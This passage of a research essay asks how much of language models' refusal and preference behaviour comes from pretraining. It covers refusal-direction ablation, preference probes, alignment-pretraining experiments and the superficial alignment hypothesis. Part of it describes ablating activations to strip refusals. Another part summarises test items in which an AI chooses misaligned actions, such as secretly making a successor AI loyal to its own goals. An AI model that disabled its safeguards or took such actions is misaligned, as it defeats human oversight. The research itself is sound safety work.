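Repeating the experiment with the base versions of these models might be inconclusive. A commenter on *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) points out that the pretraining data for Qwen2 included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. A newer "base" model may therefore have been trained on many polite answers to requests before its developers officially tuned it.

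LLaMA-7B is weaker than these models but better suited to this question. Its web text dates from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the model can't have learned assistant behavior from ChatGPT's answers. It could still have learned from text about butlers, customer service and fictional robots.

### Base models that refuse

Refusals offer a test that needs no preference pairs. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA-7B, and counted replies that began with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" as refusals. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and their chat versions refused 90%. LLaMA-7B refused about half, so the other two also averaged about half. Base and chat models both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't just failing to answer.

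Small changes to a prompt can greatly alter a base model's output, so Kissane and colleagues warn against relying on the exact rates. Qwen worked with its usual chat format. Gemma mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense when given its own format, so they used a slightly different one that labelled the speakers "user" and "assistant". For LLaMA-7B, they used the usual prompt for Vicuna, its chat version, but removed the description of an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", leaving only the speakers' labels.

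The label "assistant" may have been enough to suggest a refusal. One commenter remarks that a base model would probably portray a "henchman" as having fewer scruples. But the label works as a cue only if the model has learned how assistants tend to respond to harmful orders. The low refusal rate on harmless requests also shows that the model reacts to the content of a request, though it might react only to alarming words. Harmless requests that contain such words, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, would test this.

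An additional check used Pythia 12B, whose training data, the Pile, is a public dataset that predates ChatGPT. When the prompt contained only the speakers' labels, Pythia refused 13% of the harmful requests. With Vicuna's description of a helpful assistant, it refused all of them, but often by claiming that it didn't understand or couldn't help. There is no figure for harmless requests under the same prompt, so it is hard to tell how many requests Pythia refused because they were harmful.

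Kissane and colleagues also examined how the refusals come about. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions and took the difference as the "refusal direction". If $\hat r$ is this direction scaled to length one, they could remove it from any activation $h$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

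Removing the direction almost eliminated refusals in the base versions of Qwen and Gemma, even when the direction came from the chat version. Adding it made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and some harmless ones too. Chat training therefore seems to have strengthened a mechanism that these two base models already had.

LLaMA-7B was different. Adding the direction produced more refusals, but removing it didn't stop them. Its refusals were also short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralising, so chat training may have changed more in this older model. Qwen and Gemma may have learned to copy ChatGPT's refusals during pretraining, which could explain the difference, but so could LLaMA-7B's general weakness. The two older models show that a base model can refuse without having been trained on ChatGPT's output, but the more polished refusals of newer base models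 may well depend on it.

### Preferences in a model's activations

A model that refuses harmful requests may still be unable to tell which of two ordinary answers is better. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) looked for this ability by comparing the activations of Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 as they processed chosen and rejected responses. The activations for the two kinds of response overlapped heavily, but their centres were clearly separated, even in models that had only been pretrained.

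They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that turns an activation $h$ into a score:

$$f(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from up to 500 labelled pairs. The probe can then label more than 50,000 further pairs by scoring both responses in each pair and marking the higher-scoring one as chosen. The table compares the accuracy of probes on pretrained models with that of asking the instruction-tuned version of the same model which response is better.

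| Model and method | HH-RLHF (%) | Nectar (%) | UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B, probe | 57.7 | 75.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, asking | 49.6 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, probe | 61.5 | 79.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, asking | 48.7 | 66.7 | 54.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, probe | 58.2 | 77.7 | 62.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, asking | 51.2 | 85.0 | 63.4 |

Asking Qwen 3 0.6B was no better than guessing on any of the three datasets, although its activations contained useful information about all of them. The figures for HH-RLHF are better than they look, because people agree on that dataset only about 63% of the time. Probes on models that had also been through preference training were at most about two points more or less accurate, so most of this information didn't come from later training.

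Galatolo and Beloucif also report that the centres of the two groups are 2.63 to 3.75 standard deviations apart, far above 0.8, the usual threshold for a large effect. These distances exaggerate the separation, and accuracy on new pairs is a much better measure of it. If chosen and rejected responses differed by 2.63 standard deviations on a single scale, picking the higher one would be right about 97% of the time. But over many dimensions, small chance differences add up. With 250 responses in each group and 1,000 unrelated dimensions, for example, chance alone would put the centres about $\sqrt{2 \times 1000/250} \approx 2.8$ standard deviations apart.

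Kissane and colleagues took care to rule out memorised labels. A probe on Llama 2 reached 78.3% on Nectar, even though Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, four months before Nectar appeared. They also report that Llama 2's knowledge ends in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so copying from ChatGPT is an unlikely explanation too.

Surface cues are harder to exclude. On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the probes made most of their mistakes on pairs of responses with similar lengths. Galatolo and Beloucif suggest that such pairs are the most subjective, but a probe that partly measured length would make the same mistakes. On Nectar, the errors tended to involve responses of different lengths, and they recommend trying a training set with balanced lengths. Until someone does, no one can rule out that part of the 75% to 79% accuracy on Nectar comes from length.

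Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the model uses the information. The probe is a separate classifier whose weights come from the researchers' labels. If changing the activations along the direction $w$ left the model's next words unchanged, the model wouldn't be using what the probe measures. When Kissane and colleagues changed activations in this way for refusals, the models' behaviour changed. Galatolo and Beloucif only measured activations. The contrast between Qwen 3 0.6B's probe and its answers suggests that the model doesn't use much of this information when asked for a judgement.

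A probe's results also depend on who supplied the preference labels. Galatolo and Beloucif grouped the preferences in PRISM, which come from people in many countries, by the annotators' location and age. The internal representations of chosen and rejected responses had clearly different centres in the pretrained version of Llama 3.2 1B, but the difference shrank or disappeared in the version Meta had trained further. Pretraining seems to have stored information about several groups' tastes without giving the model a settled preference of its own, and later training seems to have hidden some of that information.

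The probe's labels are good enough to train on, at least for models of 1 billion parameters or more. Galatolo and Beloucif used the probe to label 50,000 HH-RLHF pairs and compared models trained on those labels with models trained directly on the 500 human labels. They tested five models between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. With DPO, four did better with the probe's labels, and Qwen 3 0.6B did slightly worse. Direct training needed between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels to match the results from the probe's labels. The models had already had some instruction tuning, so these results are weaker evidence about pretraining than the accuracies in the table.

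### Changing the pretraining text

Probes and refusals reveal information in finished models but not which texts it came from. To find that out, researchers have to change the pretraining text and train again. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. In one version, they removed most text about AI. In two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems either behave well in high-stakes situations or deceive people and seek power.

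The researchers tested the base models on 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as secretly making a successor AI loyal to the model's own goals. The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

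| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents (%) | Textbook questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The model trained on ordinary text did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The model trained on text that contained very little about AI did better. It must have relied on other text, perhaps about how people should behave, or on which answer sounded nicer.

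The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect. Improvement on the matching questions alone would be unimpressive, because Tice and colleagues had written an average of 2,815 of these documents for each one, but the model improved about as much on the textbook questions. The textbook questions cover similar risks, so they don't show how the model would behave in a very different situation. The documents about misaligned AI had no effect on the textbook questions.

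The differences persisted after later training, which included DPO on delta-learning pairs. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The documents also worked when added late in base training. Without that prompt, the misalignment rate after all training was 13.2% for the model trained on the documents throughout and 15.2% for one trained on a tenth as many during the last 1% of base training. Training was too expensive for the researchers to repeat each version, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

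*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) added moral reflections to the pretraining data instead of stories about AI. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters wrote reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents, half of them harmful and half benign. The reflections were in the first person, averaged 53 tokens and referred to numbered articles in a constitution. Each followed a marker that would later introduce the assistant's replies in conversations. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens.

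One of their experiments comes close to demonstrating latent knowledge directly. They removed every example that cited a particular article from the later conversation training, then gave the 3B model prompts to which that article applied. The model still cited the article 21% as often as it did after the full training. A model that had never read the reflections never cited it. The researchers therefore knew that the knowledge came from the reflections, since the later training couldn't have supplied it.

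The 1.7B model's benefit from the reflections depended on the test. On moral dilemmas that the reflections hadn't covered, they reduced risky choices by only about 2 percentage points compared with ordinary pretraining. But an earlier post by Minder, Jiao and colleagues reports that they reduced the success of jailbreaks against the same model by 63%, to 1.7% on average. For the 3B model, the reduction in risky choices was about 18 points. That model was also trained on five times as much text, so the comparison doesn't show whether size or data made the difference.

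Later training determined whether the knowledge appeared. The 3B model made better choices in the dilemmas only if its conversation training was written in a similar style to the reflections. In the earlier post, the 1.7B model lost its advantage against jailbreaks when conversations used a different marker for the assistant. A base model can therefore have knowledge that ordinary assistant training doesn't bring out, so an assistant's poor performance isn't good evidence that its base model lacks the knowledge.

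Minder and colleagues also tried third-person reflections and plain summaries with the 1.7B model. On questions about the constitution, both did little better than ordinary pretraining, so the model seems to have needed text that expressed the values in the voice of the speaker it would later become. That fits the success of opposite prompts, many of which describe a speaker, such as "a very kind person". Because larger models wrote the added text in both studies, the experiments show only that pretraining text can give a small model this kind of knowledge. The refusals of LLaMA-7B and Pythia are better evidence that ordinary web text does.

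### How much later training adds

If pretraining supplies the knowledge, later training may only teach a model which part of it to use. Zhou and colleagues (2023) named this view the superficial alignment hypothesis in a paper where they turned a base model into a capable assistant with just 1,000 examples. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested it by checking how the base model ranked each token in answers from Llama 2 7B Chat. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The largest differences were in words such as "However", "cannot" and "Thank", while facts about the topic were mostly the same.

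These percentages overstate how similar the models are, because the base model always continued text that the chat model had begun. If each token had an independent 77.7% chance of matching, the base model would reproduce a 20-token answer only 0.6% of the time. A few words can also reverse the meaning of an answer. For example, the word "cannot" can turn a reply to a request for forged documents into a refusal.

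Lin and colleagues then tried to get assistant behaviour from base models without further training. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and three example answers before the user's question, about 1,000 tokens in all. In one example, the user asks about torturing a friend who stole money, and the answer comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests better options. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of responses to 800 instructions, and ChatGPT rated the safety of responses to 200 harmful ones, both from 1 to 5.

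| Model and method | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, question in a simple template | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Llama 2 7B, plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 |
| Llama 2 7B, URIAL with three examples | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| Llama 2 7B, URIAL with eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B, URIAL with three examples | 4.57 | 4.92 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 4.36 | 4.75 |

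The examples taught the models a style of answering, including how to refuse a harmful request. The examples can't have taught the models to recognise most of the harms in the 200 test instructions, so much of that ability must have come from pretraining. Llama 2 7B's low score with a simple template shows that it rarely uses this knowledge by default. The judges may have rated polite, well-organised answers too highly. Lin and colleagues also say that tuning may still be necessary for mathematics and coding.

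Critics of the hypothesis concentrate on such tasks. According to *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), models learned the style and format of a task from about 100 examples, but their reasoning kept improving with more examples. They also learned to use facts from after their pretraining data ended, so later training must have done more than bring out existing knowledge. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to give a base model only the shallow part of what a tuned model had learned. This was enough for safety and avoiding toxic language, but not for school mathematics or truthful answers to misleading questions.

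The disagreement is partly about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it by the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a score $\delta$ on a task $T$ when it can use a model's weights $\theta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

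The program may contain a prompt, training data or changes to the weights, and its length is measured in bits. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2% on GSM8K. Smaller models can need far longer programs. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, needed about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score. After its developers trained it further, programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved its score. The later training made it easy to reach the performance that pretraining had made possible, though that training included GSM8K's own practice problems.

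Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition helps to interpret RLCD, although they didn't measure harmlessness or preference labels. The phrase "giving a helpful response" takes up about 200 bits, and together with its opposite it shifted the helpfulness of LLaMA-7B's replies by roughly 0.66 standard deviations. RLCD also uses training code and about 40,000 starting conversations, which probably compress to a few megabytes. Everything else in the pairs came from LLaMA-7B, so in this sense most of what the finished assistant gained was already within reach of the base model. This isn't true of Tülu-3-8B-SFT after delta learning, because its training pairs included several hundred thousand responses from other models.
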